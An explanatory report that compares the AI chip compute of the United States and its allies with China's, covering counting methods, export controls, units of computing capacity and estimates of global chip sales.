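# Comparing the AI compute of the United States and its allies with China's

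## The comparison and three ways to count

In discussions of artificial intelligence, compute means the combined capacity of the specialized chips used to train and run AI models. Published ratios of the compute of the United States and its allies to China's differ widely, partly because data are scarce. No public register of AI chips exists, companies disclose their holdings selectively, and smuggled chips go unreported. Analysts also define what they are counting in different ways. Chips vary in speed, so analysts need a common unit to compare them, and a single chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by a company from a third.

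Governments follow the ratio because they expect economic and military power to depend on AI. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington think tank, told a congressional hearing that "the single most important input to winning is compute," according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Laboratories follow it because compute limits how capable a model they can train and how many customers they can serve. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, makes this point central to *2028* (2026), where it argues for tighter controls on its Chinese competitors. Chips are only part of the contest, however. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese policymakers as running several AI races at once, including races in model efficiency and adoption.

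### What AI chips do and who has them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and running it mostly means multiplying grids of those numbers by grids of input. A laptop's main processor handles a few varied operations at a time, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that do the same kind of multiplication at once. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a type of stacked memory placed beside these units, supplies data fast enough to keep them busy. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first developed to draw images on a screen.

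Training sets a model's parameters. The developer runs examples through the model, measures the error in its output, adjusts every parameter slightly and repeats this an enormous number of times. *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics* (Lehdonvirta, 2023) estimates that training ChatGPT would take a single GPU from a high-end home computer about 288 years. A thousand such GPUs would need three and a half months if they shared the work perfectly. In practice they lose time exchanging results throughout the run, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. Barath Harithas's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives about 25,000 GPUs for the training of GPT-4 and about 100,000 for a later cluster that xAI built in Memphis.

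Models still need chips after training. A chatbot runs its model roughly once for every word or piece of a word in an answer, and a popular service does this for millions of people at once. Developers also need chips for experiments on new methods. Much of the hardware can do all of this work, so a count of chips does not show how much of a country's capacity goes into developing new models and how much into serving users.

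Different companies design, make, own and rent the chips. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design accelerators for sale. Google and Amazon design their own, the TPU and the Trainium, and China's Huawei designs the Ascend line. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so TSMC in Taiwan manufactures its processors. Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make memory, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States depends partly on factories in allied countries for its position in AI chips, which is one reason to compare China with a group of countries and not with the United States alone.

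The largest owners of chips are the hyperscalers, the American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Smaller cloud companies, AI developers and governments own chips too. Many developers rent much of what they use. The cloud provider keeps the chips in its data center and the customer runs work on them over a network. This is called remote access, and the customer may be in a different country from the chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 2021 market study to list Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the leading providers of rented infrastructure, followed by the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent.

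### Location, owner and user

When chips are rented across borders, a country's total depends on how an analyst counts them. For example, a Malaysian company might buy 10,000 Nvidia chips, install them in a data center in Malaysia and rent all of them to an AI developer in China. An analyst could assign these chips to a country in three ways.

| Count | What decides the country | Where the 10,000 chips go |
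|---|---|---|
| By location | Where the chips stand | Malaysia, outside both blocs |
| By owner | Where the company that owns the chips has its headquarters | Malaysia, outside both blocs |
| By user | The home country of whoever runs work on the chips | China |

The developer in China is using 10,000 chips, but only the count by user assigns them to China. If an American hyperscaler owned the same chips and the developer used them for the same work, they would count toward Malaysia by location, the United States by owner and China by user.

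The count by owner assigns chips to the country of the company that owns them, even if someone else owns the building. It treats a subsidiary's chips as the parent company's, so chips owned by a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary count toward China. In the count by user, the user is the organization that runs the model, so when someone in Paris asks an American company's chatbot a question, the chips that produce the answer count toward the United States.

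Each count should include each chip only once. An analyst who switches from counting by location to counting by user therefore has to subtract the 10,000 chips from Malaysia's total before adding them to China's. If the chips are in the United States or belong to an American company, forgetting to subtract them puts them on both sides of the ratio.

The counts also suit different questions. The count by location helps with questions about electricity supply, the host country's laws and how much compute a country would still have if others cut off its access. The count by owner shows who has invested and who can redirect the capacity to other customers. The count by user comes closest to measuring what Chinese developers can train and run today, although part of that capacity is rented and lasts only as long as the contract.

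Published figures do not always fit one definition. Harithas's American total counts the chips of US laboratories, hyperscalers and smaller cloud companies, so it is roughly a count by owner. The Chinese total combines Nvidia chips modified for sale in China with Huawei's output, but leaves out smuggled chips and those Chinese companies use through foreign clouds. Using the ratio of these totals to measure what Chinese developers can use would therefore understate China's side.

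The research group Epoch AI publishes a count by location, built from customs records, and a count by owner for the five hyperscalers (both listed in its index *Geopolitics of AI*). The count by user is the hardest to make because rental contracts are mostly private. In *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu propose a related scheme with three levels: the compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the data centers' owners, and the accelerators inside. A count by chip designer would be of little use in a comparison with China, because it would credit the United States with every Nvidia chip in a Chinese data center.

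### Control

Control, meaning the power to decide who may use the chips, is separate from all three counts. Richardson and colleagues, who assembled data on 775 data center projects outside the United States, criticize earlier research for often treating a data center's location as evidence that the host country controls it. Under international law, several governments can have grounds to claim authority over the same data center, because a state has authority over what happens on its territory and can also claim authority over its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. Whether a claim amounts to control depends on how well the government can enforce it, whether the company cooperates, and what agreements exist with the other governments involved.

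In the invented case, Malaysia can inspect the data center, regulate it or limit its electricity. The Malaysian owner chooses its customers and can decline to renew the contract. China's government has authority over the developer but not over the building. Richardson and colleagues note that both China and the United States have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever it is stored.

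The United States keeps some control over the chips through export rules that cover both the first sale and later transfers, even between two foreign companies. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, even for use in another country, according to *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses sensitive exports for the Commerce Department. A sale to a Malaysian-owned company needed no license in practice until November 2026. The bureau then extended the license requirement to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-headquartered buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).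 For three years, then, a Chinese developer that wanted Nvidia chips in Malaysia had a legal reason to rent them from a local firm instead of buying them.

The United States has the most power over the chips before they ship. In guidance issued in May 2026, the bureau said that, until further notice, it was not requiring legitimate data center operators to stop using chips already in place. Malaysia, the owner and the US regulator can each make it harder for the developer to keep or expand its access, but none of them alone can guarantee that access.

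### US chip controls since 2022

The United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips for China on October 7, 2022. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified them by citing China's use of such chips in weapons, military decision-making and surveillance. The same package restricted chipmaking equipment, which limited the chips China could make as well as those it could buy.

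Nvidia's A100 and H100 now needed a license, so it sold China the A800 and H800, which fell just under the limits. Their links between chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the originals' 600. In October 2023 the bureau closed that gap by basing the limits on a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, effective November 17, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Nvidia then designed the H20, with less processing power but fast memory. In 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chip designers need for their own accelerators.

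The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to most of the world. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners could trade chips freely, while most other countries faced caps on the total computing power they could import. China, Russia and other adversaries faced a presumption of denial, meaning officials refuse a license unless the applicant gives a strong reason to grant it. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Most of the text remained in the regulations until November 2026, when the bureau removed it in a rule that also restricts Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad.

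Meanwhile, the US tightened and then loosened its policy on direct sales to China. In 2025 the administration required a license for the H20, then in August approved its sale on the condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made a larger change on January 15, 2026. Officials would now review applications to export chips to China case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. The conditions included testing by an independent American laboratory, checks on who could use the chips remotely, and a cap on sales to China at half the number of units sold for use in the United States.

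The easing covered only chips bound for China and Macau. A Chinese company that wanted the same chips for a data center in Malaysia still faced the presumption of denial, so it had a better chance of getting a license at home than abroad. Nvidia sold some chips under the new policy, but in November 2026 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt would be permanent.

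### Which countries count as allies

In the comparisons that follow, US allies are the other 31 members of NATO, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which all have defense treaties with the United States, and Taiwan, which has no such treaty but manufactures most of the advanced chips being compared. This political grouping is broader than the one US chip policy has used. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* records that the rule's 18 partners included Australia, Japan and South Korea, so at least 16 of the 31 other NATO members must have been outside the favored tier.

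This report counts the Gulf states, chiefly Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, separately. It does the same for the Southeast Asian countries that host large data centers, such as Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia. It groups Thailand and the Philippines with their neighbors, despite their defense treaties with the United States, because the same questions about ownership and Chinese customers arise across the region. Counting either group with the United States and its allies would assume an alignment that the data do not show. In Saudi Arabia, for instance, Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese companies operating data centers.

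## Choosing a unit of computing capacity

Counting chips is the simplest way to measure compute, but AI chips differ so much in speed that the count means little. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, compares two hypothetical countries that each have compute equal to 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. One has about 1.55 million chips, while the other has about 7 million weaker ones, more than four times as many for the same compute. Including chips that do no AI work distorts the comparison further. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, claimed that China makes 60% or more of the world's "mainstream chips," a category that ChinaTalk takes to include the controllers in cars and washing machines.

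Analysts convert chips into a common unit. Most such units measure peak arithmetic speed. Others are based on memory, electricity or money, and can rank the same chips differently.

### Units based on speed

A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed but makes the numbers less precise. Specification sheets therefore list several speeds for one chip, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOPS for floating-point numbers, which can represent fractions, and TOPS for integers).

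The H100-equivalent, or H100e, uses the 8-bit speed. For a group of identical chips:

H100e = number of chips × 8-bit speed of one chip ÷ 1,979

The divisor is the H100's own 8-bit speed in TFLOPS. The B300-equivalent, or B300e, works the same way with Nvidia's newer B300 as the yardstick:

B300e = number of chips × 8-bit speed of one chip ÷ 4,500

One B300e is thus about 2.3 H100e. Nvidia also sells the chip in a 72-chip rack system, the GB300, and rates each chip in it at 5,000 TFLOPS. Analysts who use that figure get 2.5 H100e.

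US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

If a chip supports several number lengths, its score is the highest product of speed and length. For the H100, the product is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits and 989 × 16 = 15,824 at 16 bits. The product stays constant as long as halving the length doubles the speed, so regulators can compare a chip that works best at 16 bits with one that works best at 8.

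All three formulas need the right speed from the specification sheet. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 TFLOPS for 8-bit work, which assumes that half the numbers are zeros in a pattern the chip can skip. Analysts normally use the "dense" rating, which makes no such assumption and is half as high. Dividing a Chinese chip's dense speed by the H100's higher figure would halve China's total. One published example of such a mistake is ChinaTalk's figure of about 10,000 TFLOPS for the dense 8-bit speed of the B200, the B300's predecessor. Nvidia's specifications work out to 4,500, or 9,000 with the zeros skipped.

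### Six chips compared

The table gives dense speeds for six chips relevant to the comparison with China. The H100 and H200 figures come from Nvidia. The B300 figures come from *NVIDIA B300*, a page by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, and the H20 figures come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. The memory figures for the two Huawei Ascend chips come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*.

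| Chip | 8-bit speed (TFLOPS or TOPS) | 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 400 W |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 700 W |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 700 W |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 | 2,250 | 268 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 1,200 W |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,500–1,600 | 780–800 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | – |
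| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | – | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | – |

Huawei's roadmap gives no power draw for the two Ascend chips and no 16-bit speed for the 950PR. The 950PR's 8-bit speed comes from Eric Xu's *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), a keynote at a Huawei conference.

The 910C's 8-bit speed is the least certain entry. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) found no published figure and assumed twice the 16-bit speed. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei engineers, indirectly supports that assumption. It reports that each chip processed 6,688 tokens (words or pieces of words) of prompt text per second, or 4.45 for each TFLOPS of its rated speed, which implies a rating of about 1,500 TFLOPS. The older Ascend 910B is harder to represent with a single figure, because its variants range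 from 280 to 400 TFLOPS at 16 bits. An analyst who knew exactly how many 910Bs China had could still be off by 40% in converting them.

The 910C also does its 8-bit arithmetic only with integers. This is adequate for running models. Zuo and colleagues converted DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model, to 8-bit integers and measured accuracy comparable to DeepSeek's own service on 16 tests. But training in 8 bits normally requires floating-point numbers, so the 910C has to train at its 16-bit speed. Compared with an H100 training in 8 bits, it is then worth about 0.4 H100e, half its usual value of 0.8. Nvidia, by contrast, has nearly dropped support for 8-bit integers from the B300, which reaches fewer than 200 TOPS in that format, less than the H20. You and colleagues avoid this problem by using each chip's highest rating at 8 bits or more, whether it is for integers or floating-point numbers.

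### Speed against memory bandwidth

A chip can only multiply numbers that have arrived from its memory. Whether arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth limits it depends on how many operations it performs on each byte (eight bits) it fetches. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on arithmetic with Huawei chips, calculates the break-even point for the H100 with 16-bit numbers. The H100 can do 989 trillion operations and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it needs about 295 operations per byte to stay busy. Work with fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units waiting for data, and only such work would run faster with more bandwidth.

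For every token a chatbot writes, the chip has to read the model's parameters again. Each 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so for a single conversation the chip performs about one operation per byte, far below 295. Providers raise this ratio by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them. But the chip also has to read a separate record of each conversation, which limits the gain. Engineers call this stage decode, and its speed is usually limited by bandwidth.

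Before a model starts its answer, it reads the user's prompt, a stage called prefill. The chip can process thousands of prompt tokens each time it reads the parameters, so computing speed is usually the limit. Training also handles many tokens together, and *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, treats it as limited mainly by computing speed. Huawei has designed separate chips for prefill and decode. Xu presented the 950PR, which has cheaper and slower memory, as a chip for prefill and recommendation systems. The 950DT, a sister chip with 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, is for decode and training. Xu grouped training with decode because it also needs fast memory and fast links between chips, so training does not depend on computing speed alone.

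The next table converts the specifications into H100s by speed and by bandwidth, and adds each chip's TPP.

| Chip | H100e (8-bit speed) | H100s by memory bandwidth | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 2,368 |
| H100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 15,832 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 15,832 |
| B300 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 54,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.8 | 1.0 | about 12,500 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8,000 |

The choice between computing speed and memory bandwidth matters most for the H20. By speed, 100,000 H20s are equivalent to 15,000 H100s, but by bandwidth they are equivalent to about 119,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts in H100 equivalents (H100e) but acknowledges that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running models.

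Erich Grunewald, who forecasts China's chip purchases, uses the B300 as the yardstick. On Grunewald's ratios the B300 is about 5 times as fast as the 910C and has 2.5 times its memory bandwidth. For 100,000 Ascend 910Cs that gives:

By speed: 100,000 ÷ 5 = 20,000 B300e

By bandwidth: 100,000 ÷ 2.5 = 40,000 B300e

A B300 has 3.8 times the speed of an H200 and 1.7 times the bandwidth, so 100,000 H200s are about 26,000 B300e by speed and 59,000 by bandwidth. The speed figure is the better guide for a company training a model, and the bandwidth figure is better for a company that mostly generates text for users.

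Grunewald's speed ratios are larger than the 8-bit speeds imply. At 8 bits, the B300 is only 2.3 times as fast as the H200. Grunewald's ratio of 3.8 matches a ratio of TPPs. The GB300 does 15,000 TFLOPS at 4 bits, which gives a TPP of 60,000 (15,000 × 4), or 3.8 times the H200's 15,832. With 8-bit speeds, the same 100,000 H200s would be 44,000 B300e and the 910Cs about 35,000. So two analysts can both write "B300e" and mean quite different amounts of compute. To convert Grunewald's speed-based totals into H100e, a reader has to multiply by about 3.8, not 2.3.

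H100e and B300e are fair units for training and prefill as long as everyone calculates in 8 bits. Memory bandwidth is a fairer measure for decode. Since the split between these tasks is unknown, a careful comparison should give both measures. The choice matters more for China's total than for the American one, because the two measures give different results for a fleet with many H20s but nearly the same result for a fleet of H100s and B300s. Epoch AI found Huawei's output closer to Nvidia's when measured by bandwidth than by computing power. Both measures are peak ratings, and weaker networks or software can keep chips further below their peak.

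### How 4-bit arithmetic changes the ratio

Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, can also calculate with 4-bit numbers. The B200 does 9,000 TFLOPS at 4 bits, the usual doubling of its 8-bit speed. The B300 has the same 8-bit speed but does 13,500 TFLOPS at 4 bits. The B300's TPP is therefore 36,000 at 8 bits and 54,000 at 4 bits, and the export rules count the higher figure. IFP warns that this can make TPP misleading in comparisons across chip generations.

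The choice between 8-bit and 4-bit performance has a large effect on comparisons with China. The B300 is 4.5 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 chips at 8 bits and 6.75 times as fast at 4 bits. IFP estimated that if China could neither buy nor smuggle American chips, the US would gain 21 times as much new compute as China in 2026 with Blackwell chips counted at 8 bits, and 49 times as much with them counted at 4 bits.

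The higher ratio is right only to the extent that developers calculate in 4 bits. In December 2025 IFP found no evidence that any company was using the extra 4-bit speed for training at scale. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, for example, stored some numbers in 4 bits but mixed them with longer ones, so the chips had to do the arithmetic at 8 bits or more. ChinaTalk later wrote that newer models were being trained in 4 bits. If that practice spreads, 8-bit units will increasingly understate the capacity of the newest chips.

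Decode benefits less from 4-bit arithmetic because it is limited by how fast the chip can fetch data. An H200 cannot calculate in 4 bits, but it can store parameters in 4 bits and convert them to 8 bits before multiplying, which halves the data it has to fetch. Measuring capacity by 4-bit speed would therefore exaggerate the B300's advantage over the H200 for decode.

Even an 8-bit unit favors newer designs over older ones if the work still uses longer numbers. Nvidia's preliminary figures for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, are 17,500 TFLOPS at 8 bits and 4,000 at 16 bits. One Rubin chip is therefore equivalent to 8.8 H100s at 8 bits but 4 at 16 bits.

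### Megawatts and dollars

Analysts often know how much electricity a data center can draw before they know which chips are inside. The power supply limits how many chips a site can run, but the compute per megawatt depends on the chips. IFP lists the maximum draw of an eight-chip server as 15.1 kilowatts for the B300 and 10.2 for the H200. At those rates, 100 megawatts would run about 53,000 B300s (120,000 H100e) or 78,000 H200s (78,000 H100e). A comparison in megawatts therefore overstates the relative compute of a country with older or less efficient chips.

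The power rating of the chip alone is also too low for this calculation. SemiAnalysis puts the B300 at 1,200 watts by itself and about 1,900 watts with its share of the host processor, networking and cooling. Dividing 100 megawatts by 1,200 watts would give 83,000 chips, which is over 50 percent too many.

Dollars measure investment, but the amount of compute a dollar buys depends on the buyer. Amazon's in-house Trainium2 costs the company about $4,000 per chip, according to an estimate cited by You and colleagues, while an H100 sells for over $20,000. The Trainium2 has about two thirds of the H100's speed. A billion dollars would therefore buy Amazon roughly 165,000 H100e of its own chips, but fewer than 50,000 H100e of Nvidia's.

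Performance per dollar is more useful for judging what a buyer with a fixed budget can achieve. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. On its figures, the B300 delivers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT and the same bandwidth per dollar.

Marketing figures can combine several of these effects. Nvidia advertised Blackwell as 30 times better than the H200 at running models. IFP attributed a factor of 2 to 4-bit numbers, 3.5 to better networking and 2.5 to Blackwell's higher price, which left an advantage of about 1.7 times per dollar. That figure assumes H200s can be networked as well as Blackwell chips. If they can't, IFP's industry contacts put the advantage at 2.5 to 5 times for typical large models. Nvidia cites SemiAnalysis tests from April 2026 in which running one open model cost $0.02 per million tokens on a B200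 and $0.09 on an H100. That ratio of about 4.5 is in the upper part of the contacts' range, though the two chips ran different software.

### What Chinese official figures count

Chinese statistics often use "computing power" in a broader sense than AI compute. In September 2026, Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference that China had 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46% (Li 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, in the state-run *Global Times*). That is a ratio of 2.2 to 1, far below IFP's 21 to 1 or 49 to 1 for new AI compute. Part of the difference is that Wu was describing all existing capacity, while IFP was describing one year's additions. Wu's percentages also appear to cover a wider class of machines, although Li does not specify which machines or what number length.

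The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, publishes much of China's data on computing capacity. In white papers from the early 2020s, it converted the speeds of ordinary servers, supercomputers and AI accelerators to 32-bit speeds and added them together. At the September conference, its chief engineer, He Baohong, spoke of "comprehensive computing capacity," which also includes storage and networks. The category closest to AI compute is "intelligent computing," which he said had grown 177% in the year to June 2026.

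Including ordinary servers and counting in 32 bits both make the gap between countries look smaller. The H100's basic 32-bit speed is 67 TFLOPS, about a thirtieth of its 8-bit speed, so ordinary servers make up a much larger share of the total at 32 bits. Suppose one country has 1 million H100s and 10 million ordinary servers, and another has 100,000 H100s and 8 million servers, with each server running at 5 TFLOPS. The first has ten times as much AI compute, but only 2.5 times as much total compute at 32 bits (117 million TFLOPS against 46.7 million). A conversion that reduced the accelerators' figures less would also shrink the lead less.

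Wu's percentage therefore cannot be applied to a total for AI chips. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 20 million H100e worldwide, and 21% of that would be 4.2 million. But ChinaTalk's own chip count, from earlier in 2026, was about 1.8 million H100e inside China, or 2.8 million including rented capacity abroad. Wu's figures also leave out America's allies, so they cover only part of the US-and-allies side of the comparison.

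A figure for AI compute alone is easier to check. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's estimate cited a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaFLOPS (thousands of TFLOPS) at the end of 2025. The comment does not give the number length. The total would equal about 800,000 H100s at 8 bits, about 1.6 million at 16 bits, and 24 million at the H100's basic 32-bit speed, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world. The 16-bit reading is the most plausible because it is closest to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million.

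## Estimating the world's chips and who owns them

No list of data centers is complete enough to give a world total for AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled a large list and estimated that it covered only 10 to 20% of existing capacity. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Sales are easier to track, because a handful of companies design most of the world's AI chips, and they or their suppliers report revenue every quarter. Epoch AI therefore estimates how many chips five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) have sold or deployed, converts them to H100e, and divides them among owners.

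### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the total, so its figures matter most. You et al., who built the sales dataset at Epoch AI, start with the quarterly revenue Nvidia reports from "compute," which excludes networking equipment. They assume that 95 to 99% of it comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. Executives' comments on earnings calls show roughly how the revenue divides among chip models. The researchers divide each model's revenue by its average price to get the number of chips, then convert that number to H100e.

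The table shows a simplified calculation for a quarter with $40 billion of hardware revenue. Its inputs are round numbers close to Epoch AI's for the third quarter of 2025.

| Chip | Share of revenue | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 8% | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 128,000 | 1.0 | 128,000 |
| B200 | 32% | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 346,000 | 2.53 | 875,000 |
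| B300 | 60% | $24.0 billion | $43,000 | 558,000 | 2.53 | 1,412,000 |
| Total | 100% | $40.0 billion | – | 1,032,000 | – | 2,415,000 |

Epoch AI's estimates for that quarter total 2.37 million H100e, nearly the same figure. The factor of 2.53 comes from the higher speed rating of B200s and B300s in Nvidia's rack systems. Adding up the quarters since the start of 2022 gives Nvidia's cumulative sales.

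Prices are hard to determine because Nvidia rarely discloses them. Apple reportedly paid $51,000 to $55,000 per chip for B300 racks, while an estimate from the bank HSBC works out to about $42,000. Both figures include networking gear and other parts that do not all count as Nvidia's compute revenue. You et al. use a range of $38,000 to $49,000. In the simplified quarter, that range would mean 632,000 B300s at the low price and 490,000 at the high price.

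To combine many such ranges, You and colleagues run a simulation that picks a random value for each price and revenue share, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The middle result is the estimate, and the range that holds the middle 90% of results is the confidence interval.

Nvidia has also disclosed some totals that can be used to check the estimates. In late 2025 Jensen Huang said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwells outside China. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so the second figure means 3 million chips by the usual count. Reading it as 6 million chips would overstate the total by about 7.6 million H100e. The model of You and colleagues gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period. Together these equal about 10.7 million H100e, 8% less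 than the 11.6 million that Huang's corrected figures imply.

The Hopper figures are not a fully independent test of the model. After You and colleagues fixed an error in it, its Hopper estimate exceeded the number Huang had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions slightly. Blackwell is a better test, and the model's estimate there is 15% low. Its Blackwell prices may be too high, or it may assign too much revenue to Hopper.

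The other designers need different methods:

- Google buys its TPUs through the American chip company Broadcom, which earned about $13 billion from custom AI chips in its 2025 fiscal year, roughly $12 billion of it from Google. You and colleagues estimate the price of a TPU from its manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin: price = cost ÷ (1 − margin). At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $12,500.
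- Amazon keeps its Trainium chips and rents many of them out, mostly to Anthropic, so it has no revenue from chip sales to divide by a price. Two data center campuses built for Anthropic held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. You and colleagues take this to be about half of all those deployed, which gives 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.
- AMD reports its accelerators together with ordinary server processors. The main anchor is its statement that accelerators earned more than $5 billion in 2024.
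- For Huawei, You and colleagues combine other analysts' estimates of shipments.

The mix of chip models can affect total compute more than the number of chips. In January 2026, You and colleagues revised their TPU estimates to reflect a faster switch to newer versions. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5%, but raised their estimated combined compute by 36%.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates the Nvidia figures as the most reliable and the Trainium figures as the least. For most entries, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. The dataset leaves out smaller designers, including Meta and Microsoft, which make some accelerators of their own. Huawei is the only Chinese designer included, so China's total is somewhat too low.

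### Checking sales against components

Every accelerator needs a processor, memory and packaging, so the supply of these parts limits how many chips companies can have sold. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a dataset that tracks three components from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025: advanced silicon wafers from TSMC, which become the processors; high-bandwidth memory; and CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining processors and memory on a shared base. Epoch AI calculates how much of each part the estimated chip sales would have required and compares the result with analysts' estimates of supply.

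In the simplified quarter, for example, the 558,000 B300s would need about 150 million gigabytes of memory, at 268 gigabytes each. If memory makers had supplied only 120 million gigabytes for these chips, Nvidia could have built at most 448,000 of them, and $24 billion of revenue would imply a price of nearly $54,000 each. That would mean either that the assumed price of $43,000 was too low or that the B300's assumed share of revenue was too high.

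Comparing chip sales with the supply of parts also requires matching the dates. Manufacturers use memory and wafers before the finished chip goes on sale, so Epoch AI assigns parts to the quarter in which factories used them. When supply is growing quickly, comparing a quarter's sales with the same quarter's parts could hide an overestimate of sales, because the chips sold were made from an earlier, smaller supply.

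The scarcest component sets the tightest upper limit on an estimate of chip production. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited production in 2025, while processors did not. Checking an estimate against wafer supply alone could therefore fail to show that it is too high.

Supply estimates can also be wrong. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used packaging allocations to forecast that Amazon would receive 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. A later estimate by You et al. was about 2 million.

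### From chips sold to chips running

Sales overstate installed capacity because some old chips have left service and some new ones are not yet running. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but this error is small because sales have grown so fast. Its entries for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e, so subtracting every chip sold in those two years would lower its total through the end of 2025 by only 8%.

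The delay between sale and installation matters more. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers chips to its direct customer, which is often a company that assembles servers. The servers then have to reach a data center, where technicians install and connect them. CoreWeave, the largest cloud company that specializes in AI, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it reported only weeks.

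Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) shows how the delay between selling chips and running them affects the world total. Companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in operation if chips take one quarter to start running, or about 12 million if they take two. All three figures exclude chips that designers have made but not sold. Nvidia alone held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025.

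The delay also affects comparisons between countries. China's share of cumulative sales has fallen, so a smaller proportion of its compute is new than in the rest of the world. If installation takes equally long everywhere, counting only running chips reduces China's total by a smaller percentage than everyone else's.

### The world total and its growth

Published world totals differ partly because their data end at different points in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave more than 15 million H100e when the dataset launched. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives 17.1 million. The entries in Epoch AI's table from late January 2026 add up to about 18 million but include only the first 26 days of Nvidia's fourth quarter. The figure of 20 million, published in May, covers the whole year. The rise from 15 to 20 million mostly reflects more complete data for 2025,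 not chips sold in early 2026.

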